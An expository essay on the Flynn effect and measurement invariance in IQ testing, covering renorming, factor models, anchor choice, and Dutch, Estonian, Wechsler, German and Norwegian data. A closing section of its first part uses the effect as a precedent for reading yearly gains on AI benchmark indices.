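# The Flynn effect as a precedent for reading yearly gains on AI benchmarks

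## The Flynn effect, general intelligence and what a rising score can mean

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ test performance from one generation to the next, about three points a decade in much of the twentieth century. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray named it in *The Bell Curve* (1994) after James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand who documented the rise in the 1980s. Psychologists agree that scores rose but disagree about whether the people taking the tests became more intelligent. Much of the dispute is over the statistical question of whether a test measures the same ability in the same way in two generations. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where new models score higher every year on standard sets of tasks.

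### How renorming exposed the rise

An IQ is a comparison with other people. The number of questions a person answers correctly, the raw score, means little by itself, so a publisher first gives a new test to a large sample that stands for the whole population. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, describe the convention: the average raw score in this standardisation sample becomes an IQ of 100, and one standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how widely scores spread) becomes 15 points. Anyone who takes the test afterwards gets a score on that scale:

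IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

Psychologists call the resulting conversion table the test's norms. The major tests are revised periodically, and each new version sets 100 as the average score of a new sample. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), for example, appeared in 1949, the WISC-R in 1974 and the WISC-III in 1991. The average child therefore scored 100 in both 1950 and 1975, even if the average child in 1975 would have answered more of the same questions correctly. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* points out that the only way to compare the difficulty of two versions is to have the same people take both.

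In an invented example, children in a 1947 sample answer 36 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and children in a 1972 sample average 40 on the same questions with the same standard deviation. A child who answers 40 correctly has an IQ of 108 on the 1947 norms and 100 on the 1972 norms.

Flynn found this pattern by accident, as he recalled in *Searching for Justice* (1999). In 1981, while analysing the mental tests of the American armed forces, he checked the manuals of the leading IQ tests, the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet, to see whether the military tests correlated with them. The manuals had no such data, but each had a table for people who had taken both the new version and its predecessor, which the publisher had printed to show that the two versions ranked people alike. In every table, people scored higher on the older version. Those who averaged 100 on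 the WISC-R, with norms from 1972, averaged 108 on the WISC, with norms from 1947 and 1948. The only explanation Flynn could see was that the later sample had set a standard 8 points higher than the sample from about 25 years earlier.

That is a little too quick, because a revision changes a test's questions as well as its norms. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, distinguish two ways of detecting the Flynn effect and give a weakness of each. Researchers can give one group both an old and a new version of a test, but measurement artefacts can distort the difference in scores. Or they can give one unchanged test to successive cohorts (groups of people born or tested in the same years), but changes in who takes the test, or in testing conditions, can be mistaken for a change in ability. Flynn went on to use both methods.

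The *Harvard Educational Review* found the evidence from the manuals fragmentary and unconvincing. Flynn then tried to locate every study in which one group had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests, and found 73 studies with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. He reported in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1984 that White Americans had gained about 13.8 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. The rate was roughly uniform over the period and similar at all ages.

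Arthur Jensen, a psychologist and a leading theorist of general intelligence, wrote to Flynn with four reservations. The samples might be biased, so he wanted mass testing, such as that of draft registrants. He wanted the tests to stay unaltered, with trends measured in raw scores. He wanted the participants to be adults, because children might merely be reaching their peak earlier than their parents had. He also wanted tests that depended as little as possible on schooling, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Jensen expected no gains on Raven's, and Flynn expected negligible ones.

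In 1987 Flynn published data from 14 nations, later extended to 20, that met the demands about samples, unchanged tests and adults. Both men were wrong about Raven's, because the largest gains anywhere were on tests of that type. The best evidence came from the armed forces of the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway, which had tested nearly whole cohorts of young adults between 1952 and 1982. Three of the four countries gained 18 to 20 IQ points in a generation. Norway gained at a similar rate until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. Flynn's merged series for the four countries rose by about 6 points a decade, twice the American rate on the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests.

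The gains were smaller on tests closer to what schools teach. Flynn estimated the gains per 30-year generation at about 18 points on Raven's, between 9 and 18 on the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, and about 9 on purely verbal tests. Gains on the Wechsler subtests for arithmetic, general information and vocabulary were small or nil, at least in English-speaking countries.

### The size of the effect and its present state

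Pietschnig and Voracek carried out the first formal meta-analysis of the whole literature, combining 271 independent samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants tested between 1909 and 2013. They estimated that full-scale IQ, the overall score on a test battery, rose by 2.8 points a decade. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning with little prior knowledge, rose by 4.1 points a decade, and scores on crystallised tests, which require acquired knowledge, rose by 2.1. The total gain over the century was about two standard deviations, or 30 points.

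The familiar figure of three points a decade is an average of rates that varied widely. Scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the two world wars and 0.21 during the Second World War. Gains recovered after the 1940s and weakened again after the 1970s. From 1987 to 2011, the last period in the data, scores on crystallised tests rose by only 0.04 points a year, while fluid scores rose at roughly half their earlier rate.

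The latest evidence for American adults comes from the WAIS-5, the 2024 version of Wechsler's adult test. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) uses data from two studies in the test's manual. In one, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the WAIS-5 and its 2008 predecessor, some starting with the new test and some with the old so that practice would not favour either. They averaged 101.6 on the old test and 99.7 on the new one, a difference of 1.9 points, or 1.2 points a decade. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the current children's test, and the difference was again 1.2 points a decade. The same kind of comparison between the two previous adult versions had given 2.6 to 2.8 points a decade.

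The exact agreement between the two studies, which Winter and colleagues treat as a degree of cross-validation, is weaker support than it looks because both estimates are imprecise. A rough calculation from the correlations they report, with the usual standard deviation of 15, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.8 points a decade for the larger study and from slightly below zero to about 2.7 for the sixteen-year-olds, before any error in the norms themselves. A slowdown among adults is likely, but its size is uncertain. The test also changed between editions. Full-scale IQ on the WAIS-5 uses seven subtests, down from ten on its predecessor, and gives less weight to working memory and processing speed. Each subtest has its own history of gains, so a different mixture can produce a different trend, and Winter and colleagues say this may explain part of the apparent decline. No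 one under 16 took part in either study.

The rate can affect whether a person can be executed in the United States. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002, and professional guidelines tell psychologists diagnosing it to subtract 0.3 points for every year that a test's norms are out of date. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row who scored 80 on a test with norms 16.5 years old, in a state where the adjusted score must be 75 or below to qualify. The standard correction lowers his score to 75, but at 1.2 points a decade it would be 78 and he would not qualify.

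The trend has stopped or reversed in several countries. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) lists stagnating or falling scores in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, and suggests that influences such as better nutrition and medical care around birth may have reached their limit. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reviews the Nordic record, much of which comes from conscripts. Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and were falling by the early 2000s. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell, and Norwegian gains lasted until the mid-1990s. In Germany, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that 15-year-olds' scores fell on a test of reasoning with geometric figures.

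### The paradox of a literal reading

At three points a decade, IQ scores rise 30 points in a century. The average person of 1900 would therefore score about 70 on the norms of 2000, two standard deviations below the mean and low enough for psychologists to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Read literally, this puts about half the population of 1900 at or below that level, although the diagnosis also requires difficulties in everyday functioning.

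Flynn also had data that supported a similar conclusion without extrapolation. The British psychologist John Raven had compared people aged 25 to 65 who took the matrices test in 1942 with people of the same ages who took it in 1992, and had arranged the scores by year of birth. About 90% of Britons born in 1877 scored below the 5th percentile of those born in 1967, an IQ of about 75. Flynn granted that the samples were not the best and that the method exaggerates the difference, because the oldest group took the test at 65 and performance on it declines with age. He still thought it hard to defend any figure below 70%. He asked whether it was reasonable to suppose that 70% of late nineteenth-century Britons could not have understood the rules of cricket.

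In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn wrote that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. For many years he took the second view, partly because he saw no sign of the cultural renaissance that such a large gain in intelligence should have brought. This doubt concerns comparisons across time. Graham (2001) cautions that the Flynn effect has little bearing on whether a test is valid among people of the same period. A test can rank the schoolchildren of 1972 quite well and still give a misleading comparison between them and the schoolchildren of 1947.

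The rise in scores is undisputed. A stronger claim is that people also improved at a real skill that they use outside the testing room. This would be true if, for example, they had become better at sorting things into abstract categories. A still stronger claim is that general ability rose. To examine that claim, psychologists need a definition of general ability precise enough to predict which scores should have risen and by how much.

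### The general factor and the model behind it

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In a battery of vocabulary, arithmetic, block puzzles and strings of digits to remember, the subtests all correlate positively with each other, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical factor that summarises it. The usual model treats a person's score on each subtest as a sum:

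score = intercept + loading × *g* + remainder

Here *g* is the person's position on the factor, measured in standard deviations from the average of some reference group. The loading is how strongly the subtest's score depends on *g*. The intercept is the score expected from someone whose *g* is zero, so if it shifts, the subtest has become easier or harder for people of the same ability. The remainder covers everything else, including skills specific to the subtest and luck on the day.

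Nobody observes *g* directly. If the subtests are on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and their remainders are uncorrelated, the model implies that the correlation between any two subtests equals the product of their loadings. Subtests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, should correlate at 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the table of observed correlations.

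Because the remainders average out to zero, a cohort's average score on a subtest is the intercept plus the loading times the cohort's average *g*, which psychologists call its latent mean. For two cohorts with the same loadings, the gain from one to the other is therefore

gain = shift in intercept + loading × rise in latent mean

Although *g* successfully describes differences between people of one generation, this does not show which of these terms produced the gain. Correlations depend on how people differ from one another. If every child in a cohort answered four more questions correctly, the average would rise, but every correlation and loading would stay the same. Inferring a change in average *g* from the correlations is also unsafe. Several researchers have tracked the strength of the positive manifold over time, assuming that a stable pattern together with rising scores means rising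 *g*, and that weakening correlations mean separate gains on the subtests. Giangrande and colleagues object that the strength of correlations also depends on loadings and on the variance of the remainders, so it does not translate directly into a change in average *g*.

Flynn challenged Jensen, who held that Raven's and the Wechsler tests were almost pure measures of *g*, to explain how one generation could outscore another by 15 or 18 points on such tests without being superior in *g* to virtually the same extent. An intercept shift in the equation is one possible explanation, because a test can have a high loading in both generations and still have become easier for the later one at the same level of *g*. Whether this happened is an empirical question that gains on a single test cannot settle, since a single gain is compatible with any split between the equation's two terms.

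The split has testable consequences once there are several subtests. One approach is to check whether the subtests with the highest loadings on *g* gained the most, but the result depends on how the analyst ranks them. Jensen took Raven's, a fluid test, as a marker of *g*, while Pietschnig and Voracek, following other research, classed crystallised tests as the most closely related to *g* and fluid tests as the least. The large gains on fluid tests therefore look like gains in *g* under Jensen's ranking but not under Pietschnig and Voracek's. A more demanding approach is to estimate the loadings and intercepts from the cohorts' own scores.

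### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group or period compared. If it holds between 1950 and 2000, two people with the same *g* have the same expected score on each subtest, whichever year they took it. To test for it, an analyst fits the factor model to both cohorts at once (multi-group confirmatory factor analysis), then constrains more and more of its parameters to be equal across the cohorts, checking at which step the model stops fitting. *Investigating the Relation of Intelligence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents* sets out the four steps in their usual order.

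- Configural invariance requires the same factor pattern: the same subtests depend on the same factors in both cohorts. It licenses the statement that the battery has the same structure in both, and no comparison of amounts.
- Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well. One standard deviation of *g* is then worth the same number of points on a given subtest in 1950 and in 2000. Analysts may compare how widely people spread on *g*, or how strongly *g* goes with school marks, but they still may not compare averages.
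- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. A person at a given level of *g* now has the same expected score in either cohort, so any difference between the cohorts' average scores must come from a difference in latent means. This is the step that a claim about rising *g* needs.
- Strict invariance adds equal residual variances, meaning that scores scatter around their expected values to the same degree in both cohorts. Differences in the spread of the scores, as well as in their averages, then come from the factor alone.

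A step fails if it makes the model fit the data much worse. Analysts judge this with a significance test and with indices such as the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and rates the model against one in which the subtests are unrelated. A common rule of thumb treats a drop of more than 0.01 as failure. The same steps work for any two groups, and *Collecting big data with small screens* applied them to children who did the same seven tasks, some at school and some in a laboratory. Forcing the loadings to be equal did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.107, with a CFI lower by 0.004), but forcing the intercepts to be equal did (p < 0.001, with a CFI lower by 0.015). The tasks therefore measured the ability about equally well in both settings, but differences in ability alone could not explain the differences in scores.

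Intercepts can shift between cohorts for mundane reasons. Words in a vocabulary test go out of use, and people who rely on calculators get slower at sums, regardless of any change in their reasoning. The German 15-year-olds took their figure test on paper in 2012 and on computers in 2018 and 2022. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* used invariance analysis to separate a change in ability from drift in the items. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues had examined the same question in five older test batteries in 2004.

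### Three subtests and one total

An invented example shows what equal intercepts require. Three subtests each have a standard deviation of 1, and their loadings on *g* are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in both cohorts. If *g* rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, the gain on each subtest is its loading times 0.5.

| Subtest | Loading | Gain predicted if *g* rises by 0.5 SD | Gain observed | Rise in *g* needed to explain the observed gain |
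|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

No single rise in *g* can explain all the observed gains. Subtest A's gain would require an increase of 1.25 standard deviations, and subtest C's almost none. The least-squares estimate is a rise of about 0.74, which predicts gains of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.45 on the three subtests. That is 0.40 too low for subtest A and 0.40 too high for subtest C. With 1,000 people in each cohort, the standard error of each observed gain is only about 0.045, so chance can't plausibly explain these errors. Forcing the intercepts to be equal would make the model fit much worse.

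The total score does not show this. The observed gains add up to 1.45, while the gains from a pure rise in *g* add up to 1.05. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the total rises by about 8.9 IQ points in the first case and 6.5 in the second. Someone who had only the totals would report a larger increase in intelligence in the first case, even though the subtest gains there don't follow the pattern of a pure rise in *g*. Most of the rise on subtest A is probably a test-specific gain, meaning a rise beyond what the general factor would produce, and the total does not separate it from the other gains.

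The method has two limits, and the same numbers illustrate both. The first is that it cannot detect intercept shifts that are proportional to the loadings. If *g* stays the same while the three subtests become easier by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, perhaps because schools have started to teach a habit of mind that helps most on the subtests with the highest loadings, the average scores are exactly those of a half-point rise in *g*. The equal-intercepts model then fits perfectly. With ten or fifteen subtests, proportional shifts are less likely to arise by chance, but a cause that works through whatever the high-loading subtests share would produce them every time.

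A failed test of equal intercepts shows that a rise in *g* cannot explain all of the gains, but it leaves open whether *g* rose and by how much. The gains of 1.00, 0.40 and 0.05 could come from no change in *g* and three intercept shifts of those sizes. They could also come from a rise of 0.5 in *g*, with subtest A easier by 0.60, subtest B easier by 0.05 and subtest C harder by 0.25. Three average gains are not enough to determine four unknowns, the change in *g* and the three intercept shifts. Analysts often respond by letting the intercepts that seem to have shifted differ between cohorts while holding the others equal (partial invariance). The estimated change in *g* then depends on which intercepts they hold equal. Here, holding only subtest A's intercept equal gives a rise of 1.25, while holding only subtest C's equal gives 0.08.

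A separate objection is that cognitive ability might have risen even where the gains do not follow *g*, because *g* is a statistical summary and, as Giangrande and colleagues insist, not intelligence itself. No test of invariance can answer this objection.

### Benchmarks and composite indices

The closest AI equivalent of an IQ subtest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. It might consist of several hundred programming problems, with the share that a model solves as its score. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, and evaluators then move to a harder one. A record of several years therefore has to join results from different tests, as Flynn joined successive versions of the Wechsler. A composite index does this by estimating one number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks. In a common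 design, it also assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which correspond to the intercept and the loading. The index is meant to measure general capability, the ability that raises performance across many kinds of task, and the rise of the best models on it gives a yearly rate, much like three IQ points a decade. The calculation usually assumes that a benchmark's difficulty and slope are the same for this year's models as for those of three years ago. If developers have meanwhile trained their models on material that resembles the benchmark, it has become easier at the same level of general capability, and the difference will appear in the index as progress. The Flynn effect is therefore a reason to ask of any yearly gain in AI scores whether one rise in general capability would produce the gains seen on the separate benchmarks, or whether the index is averaging test-specific gains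 that are largely unrelated.

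## Five test batteries from three countries, checked across generations

Psychologists had the data to check IQ gains this way well before anyone did so on a large scale. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five test batteries from the Netherlands, Estonia and Denmark. The three Dutch data sets were new. The other two came from published studies of Estonian schoolchildren, by Must and colleagues, and of young Danish men facing the draft, by Teasdale and Owen.

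| Battery | Who took it | Cohorts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) | Adults | 1967 and 1999 |
| Dutch Differential Aptitude Test (DAT) | Secondary-school students | 1984 and 1995 |
| RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children | Children | 1982 and 1993 |
| National Intelligence Test, Estonia | Schoolchildren | Mid-1930s and late 1990s |
| Danish draft board test | Young men | 1988 and 1998 |

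Scores had risen on all five, over intervals from a decade to about sixty years.

### How the check works in practice

For each cohort, the analyst gives a program the subtests' averages, standard deviations and correlations. The program estimates the loadings, intercepts and other parameters that best reproduce those numbers, and reports the remaining misfit as a chi-square statistic. The analyst then sets the loadings equal across cohorts, followed by the intercepts, and notes how much chi-square rises each time.

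The intercept step is demanding because it leaves the model fewer free parameters than there are average scores to match. Suppose a battery has five subtests and one factor. Two cohorts then have ten average scores between them, and the first model has ten intercepts, so it can always match the averages exactly. If the intercepts must be equal across cohorts, the model has only five, plus one parameter for the difference in latent mean. Six parameters must then reproduce ten averages, so the model can misfit in four independent ways. A model with separate verbal and spatial factors is easier to fit because it has two latent mean differences to adjust, which leaves only three ways to misfit.

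If the intercepts were equal, imposing this constraint on the one-factor model would raise chi-square by about 4 on average, and by more than 9.5 in only one comparison in twenty. The rise caused by a real shift grows in proportion to sample size, so a shift too small to matter can push chi-square far past 9.5 among tens of thousands of draftees, and a large shift can go undetected in a sample of a hundred. Analysts therefore also consult indices such as the CFI, which depend less on sample size.

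### What failed

Wicherts and colleagues concluded that invariance across cohorts was "untenable". They found uniform bias in some of the subtests. Bias is uniform when people in one cohort outscore people of equal ability in the other by the same amount at every level of ability. For example, if schools began teaching all children to sort things into categories, children of every ability level might gain two extra points on the Wechsler subtest Similarities, in which they say what two things have in common. On a graph of expected score against ability, the two cohorts form parallel lines. The slope of each line is the loading and its height is the intercept, so a uniformly biased subtest can pass the test for equal loadings but fail the test for equal intercepts.

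The finding rules out the simplest account of the Flynn effect, in which people improved in the abilities underlying the tests and every subtest score rose accordingly. It holds for batteries of quite different design, and for cohorts only eleven years apart as well as two generations apart. Flynn and Jensen, who had disagreed over whether the gains could be gains in *g*, both commented on drafts of the paper.

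A failed test of equal intercepts leaves open whether *g* rose, but later writers have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion from the study. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) cite it as their second line of evidence, after the correlations between subtest gains and *g* loadings, that the Flynn effect has no loading on *g*.

The Danish draft board adds up scores on four subtests of logical, verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning. The total had levelled off by the 1990s before starting to fall. Teasdale (2008) acknowledged that a flat total could hide different and even opposite trends in the four abilities, and credited Wicherts and colleagues with stressing the need to look at the abilities behind the total. The problem therefore affects plateaus and declines as much as gains.

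### Choosing which subtests to trust

Analysts who still want a comparison usually turn to partial invariance. They hold the intercepts of some subtests, called anchors, equal across generations and estimate the change in latent mean from those subtests alone. They let the intercepts of suspect subtests differ, which absorbs any gains on those subtests and keeps them out of the estimate.

If the anchors' scores are equally noisy, the estimate comes from a short formula:

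rise in latent mean = sum of (loading × gain) ÷ sum of (loading²), over the anchors only

The three invented subtests from the previous section, A, B and C, had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and gains of 1.00, 0.40 and 0.05 standard deviations. With A and B as anchors, the formula gives a rise of 1.08 ÷ 1.13, or 0.96 standard deviations. With B and C, it gives 0.31 ÷ 0.85, or 0.36. On the IQ scale, the same answers from the same people give a rise of 14 points or 5 points, depending on which subtests are the anchors.

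The choice matters just as much with real tests, because Flynn found small gains on vocabulary and large ones on Raven's matrices. A psychologist who considers vocabulary a stable measure, and thinks practice with abstract puzzles inflated the other scores, can free the intercepts of the other tests and conclude that *g* hardly changed. One who trusts the puzzles, and thinks vocabulary tests become harder as their words go out of use, can free the vocabulary intercept instead and conclude that *g* rose a great deal.

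There is also no agreed minimum number of anchors. Beaujean and Sheng (2014), in *Assessing the Flynn Effect in the Wechsler Scales*, note that methodologists have asked for anything from a single invariant subtest to a majority of them. In practice, analysts often choose anchors using the software's modification indices, which estimate how far chi-square would fall if each constraint were released. They release the constraint with the largest index, refit the model, and repeat until it fits acceptably. This procedure assumes that the subtests that agree with each other are the sound ones. If most of a battery had become easier and two subtests had not, it would probably release the constraints on the two that had not.

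### Looking at single questions

A subtest score is itself a total, so the same problem can recur one level down. A child's vocabulary score might rise because of a handful of words that television has made familiar. Item response theory deals with this by modelling each question separately. In one common version, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

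where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates people of higher and lower ability. Beaujean and Osterlind (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to assess the Flynn Effect*, proposed to use such models to tell a genuine increase in intelligence from a change in the properties of the questions, or to find a mixture of the two. Their data came from the children of a long-running American youth survey, who had taken a picture vocabulary test and a mathematics test.

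The analysis of individual questions follows a similar order to the analysis of subtests. In *An examination of the Flynn effect in the National Intelligence Test*, Shiu compared 890 Estonian students from 1934 with 913 from 2006, first by their summed scores on each subtest and then with item response models. In the second analysis, Shiu looked for questions that had kept their properties over the 72 years before placing the two cohorts on a common scale of ability.

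The two kinds of score can differ by several IQ points. Suppose that a test has forty questions and that ten of them, with a = 1, fall in difficulty from b = 0 to b = −1 between two cohorts. Someone of average ability (θ = 0) used to have a 50% chance of answering each of the ten correctly and now has a 73% chance. That adds 2.3 correct answers, or 4.6 IQ points if raw scores have a standard deviation of 7.5, without any change in ability. The shift is detectable because the same person does no better on the other thirty questions. If all forty had become easier by the same amount, the answers would look exactly like those of a more able cohort, and researchers could not use any item model to distinguish the two cases.

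### Eleven editions of the Wechsler tests

Beaujean and Sheng returned to whole subtests, using all editions of the American Wechsler tests: three of the preschool test (WPPSI), four of the children's test (WISC) and four of the adult test (WAIS). They aimed to estimate the change in *g* after allowing for whatever had not stayed constant. They likened the usual comparison of IQs from two editions to comparing the temperatures of two towns with thermometers that may differ in zero point, size of degree or both. The zero point corresponds to the intercept and the size of a degree to the loading.

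No one had published raw scores for the norming samples, so Beaujean and Sheng estimated the average and standard deviation of the raw scores on each subtest from the test manuals. Each manual has a table that converts raw scores on a subtest to a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The raw score opposite 10 is roughly the average child's, and the raw scores opposite 7 and 13 are one standard deviation below and above it. For example, if 7, 10 and 13 correspond to 30, 36 and 44 correct answers, the distances are 6 and 8, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average of 36 and 64, or about 7.1. These averages and standard deviations, with the correlations printed in the manuals, are enough to fit the factor model.

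They used only the subtests common to every edition of a test, five for preschoolers, eight for schoolchildren and nine for adults, and modeled them with a single factor. Within each age group, they then released equality constraints one at a time until the model fitted. The table gives the share of loadings and intercepts that remained equal. It also gives the total gain between the first and last editions, in standard deviations, estimated both in the latent mean and in the simple sum of the subtests.

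| Test and period | Age | Share invariant | Latent gain | Gain in summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPPSI, 1967–2002 | 4 | 30% | 0.65 | 1.77 |
| | 4½ | 30% | 0.00 | 1.88 |
| | 5 | 10% | 0.40 | 2.47 |
| | 5½ | 10% | 0.63 | 2.31 |
| | 6 | 43% | 3.80 | 2.52 |
| WISC, 1949–2003 | 7 | 52% | 3.53 | 2.89 |
| | 10 | 34% | 3.02 | 2.65 |
| | 13 | 23% | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| WAIS, 1955–2008 | 18–19 | 44% | 1.12 | 0.93 |
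| | 25–34 | 24% | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| | 45–54 | 39% | 1.30 | 0.90 |

In ten of the eleven groups, fewer than half of the parameters stayed the same. For two of the preschool groups, no subtest was invariant between the second and third editions, and for the 13-year-olds, no subtest was invariant between the second and fourth.

The preschool results cannot be taken at face value. Children aged four and a half gained nothing in 35 years, while six-year-olds taking the same test gained 3.8 standard deviations, or 57 IQ points. The standard errors, between 0.11 and 0.17, are too small for sampling error to explain the difference. But they don't account for possible error in the anchors, which differed between age groups and are probably the largest source of uncertainty. Beaujean and Sheng themselves suggest that no average rate for the preschool test is worth quoting.

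The figures for schoolchildren are more consistent but look too large. Between the first two editions of the WISC, the latent mean rose by 0.97 to 1.35 standard deviations, or about 15 to 20 IQ points, and the summed scores rose by about 16. But Flynn found in the manual that when the same children took both editions, the difference was only 8 points. The most likely reason is that the two editions' raw scores are based on different sets of questions. A subtest that gains a few easy questions in a revision will show higher raw scores even if the children are no different. Anchors should correct for this, but only if they did not change between editions. Wicherts and colleagues had less of this problem because they compared cohorts on the same test.

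The results are steadiest for adults, whose latent gains of 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations amount to 17 to 20 IQ points in 53 years. That is close to the familiar three points a decade and not far from the gain in summed scores. After adjusting for differences between the instruments, Beaujean and Sheng put the yearly rate at 0.30 points on the adult test, 0.73 on the children's test and 0.61 on the preschool test. They think these results may still justify adjusting IQs for old norms in death penalty cases, but that the size of the adjustment needs more thought.

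Their regression also gives reason for caution about anchors, because comparisons in which more parameters had stayed constant tended to show larger latent gains. An extra ten percentage points of invariance went with an extra 0.24 standard deviations of gain, or between 3 and 4 IQ points, which is the size of a typical decade's gain. Beaujean and Sheng regard the relationship as weak compared with the effects of time and of the test used, and it rests on 48 overlapping comparisons that are not independent.

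These results suggest that a failure of invariance does not prove that *g* stood still. On the adult test, many intercepts and loadings changed, yet the model still estimated a higher latent mean in every later edition. The results are weak evidence of how much *g* rose, because a statistical routine chose the anchors and the model had to attribute any improvement they shared to the single factor.

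### German-language tests that passed

Invariance did hold for the figure test on which German 15-year-olds' scores fell. The test worked the same way throughout the decade, so its analysts could treat the decline as a fall in reasoning with figures. If the move from paper to computers had made some questions harder than others, the invariance check should have caught it. But the check would have missed a change that made every question slightly harder, and the lower scores would have looked like a loss of ability.

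Data from Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices in German-speaking countries point the other way. Four samples designed to represent the population, totaling 1,223 people, took the test in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024, and the test was measurement invariant across them. Scores were flat for the first decade and then rose at rates of up to 11 IQ points a decade, or about 7 points over six or seven years. With roughly 300 people in each sample, chance would seldom shift the difference between two averages by more than 2.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain. A change in the kind of people who agree to take part is harder to rule out.

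In both tests, people find rules in abstract figures and need little knowledge to do so. If both tests measured *g* directly, German speakers' *g* would have fallen among 15-year-olds during much the same years that it rose in the general population. That may have happened, but it is at least as plausible that each test measures a narrower skill and that the two skills changed separately.

An invariance check on a single test cannot decide between these readings, because its model has one latent variable, which is whatever the test's questions have in common. For a good matrices test, this includes *g*, but also any skill at matrices that carries over from one puzzle to the next. Suppose the latent variable correlates at 0.8 with *g* and rises by half a standard deviation. *g* may have risen by 0.62 of a standard deviation, or it may not have changed, and the part of the skill that is independent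 of *g* may have risen by 0.83 of its own standard deviation. In either case, performance would improve on every question, and the questions' loadings and intercepts would stay the same.

Only other tests can separate the two, since a rise in *g* should also appear on tests of vocabulary, memory and speed. Another German-language data set allows this comparison. It has 36 standardisation samples from 12 tests, collected between 1996 and 2018, and covers ten of the broad abilities that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used classification of mental abilities, places one level below *g*. The changes were erratic even after checks for invariance. Acquired knowledge and efficiency of learning improved, but the ten abilities did not change together as they would have if a change in *g* had been the main cause.

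## Norwegian conscripts: one unchanged test since 1954

The Norwegian Armed Forces have given young men the same three tests every year since 1954, with only small changes, so their records cover nearly the whole male population year by year. The five batteries that Wicherts and colleagues examined included only two cohorts each, and new questions in every edition complicated the Wechsler comparisons. Norwegian scores rose for about four decades and then fell, so the data bear on both the claim that the Flynn effect was a rise in general ability and the claim that its reversal is a loss of it.

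### Three tests and a single grade

Norwegian military service was compulsory for able young men, and until recently each went before a draft board about a year before serving, usually at 18 to 20. *The Flynn Effect in Families* (2014) describes the tests they took there. The Figures test resembles Raven's matrices and has 36 puzzles, according to *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*. The Word Similarities test covers synonyms, and the Arithmetic test uses written problems to cover sums and elementary algebra.

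The armed forces standardise the three scores, average them and convert the result to a whole number from 1 to 9, called a stanine. The average stanine is 5, and each step is worth 7.5 IQ points. The stanine correlates at about 0.75 with IQ on the Wechsler adult test. Most birth years in the register contain 20,000 to 25,000 men, around 90% of those eligible, so the standard error of a year's average is about 0.1 IQ points. The series is less useful after 2008, when the armed forces began to filter out some men before the test and to include women, as RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* explains.

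Figures and Word Similarities have kept their content since 1954, but the armed forces modernised the Arithmetic questions in 1963 and replaced written answers with multiple choice in the early 1990s, around when scores peaked. Multiple choice should make a test easier because people can guess, so the new format probably did not cause scores to fall. But it could have changed the test's intercept and loading even if the young men's abilities stayed the same.

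### Up to 1993 and down again

*The Flynn Effect in Families* gives average IQs by family size, on the 1954 norms. Part of its table shows the course of the whole series:

| Years of birth | Only children | Two children | Four children | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1940 | 105.3 | 106.3 | 102.8 | 96.3 |
| 1950–1952 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 107.7 | 103.4 |
| 1962–1964 | 110.5 | 110.9 | 108.3 | 104.2 |
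| 1974–1976 | 111.7 | 112.5 | 110.1 | 106.9 |
| 1983–1985 | 110.1 | 110.5 | 109.7 | 106.4 |

The average score of men from two-child families rose by 3.8 points in the first twelve years and 2.4 in the next twenty-four, then fell by 2.0 in the following nine. Across all family sizes, the average rose by about 0.32 points a year among men born from 1950 to 1956, did not change among those born from 1960 to 1965, and fell by about 0.18 points a year among those born from 1976 to 1983. Men from the largest families gained the most, and much of the early rise occurred because very low scores disappeared.

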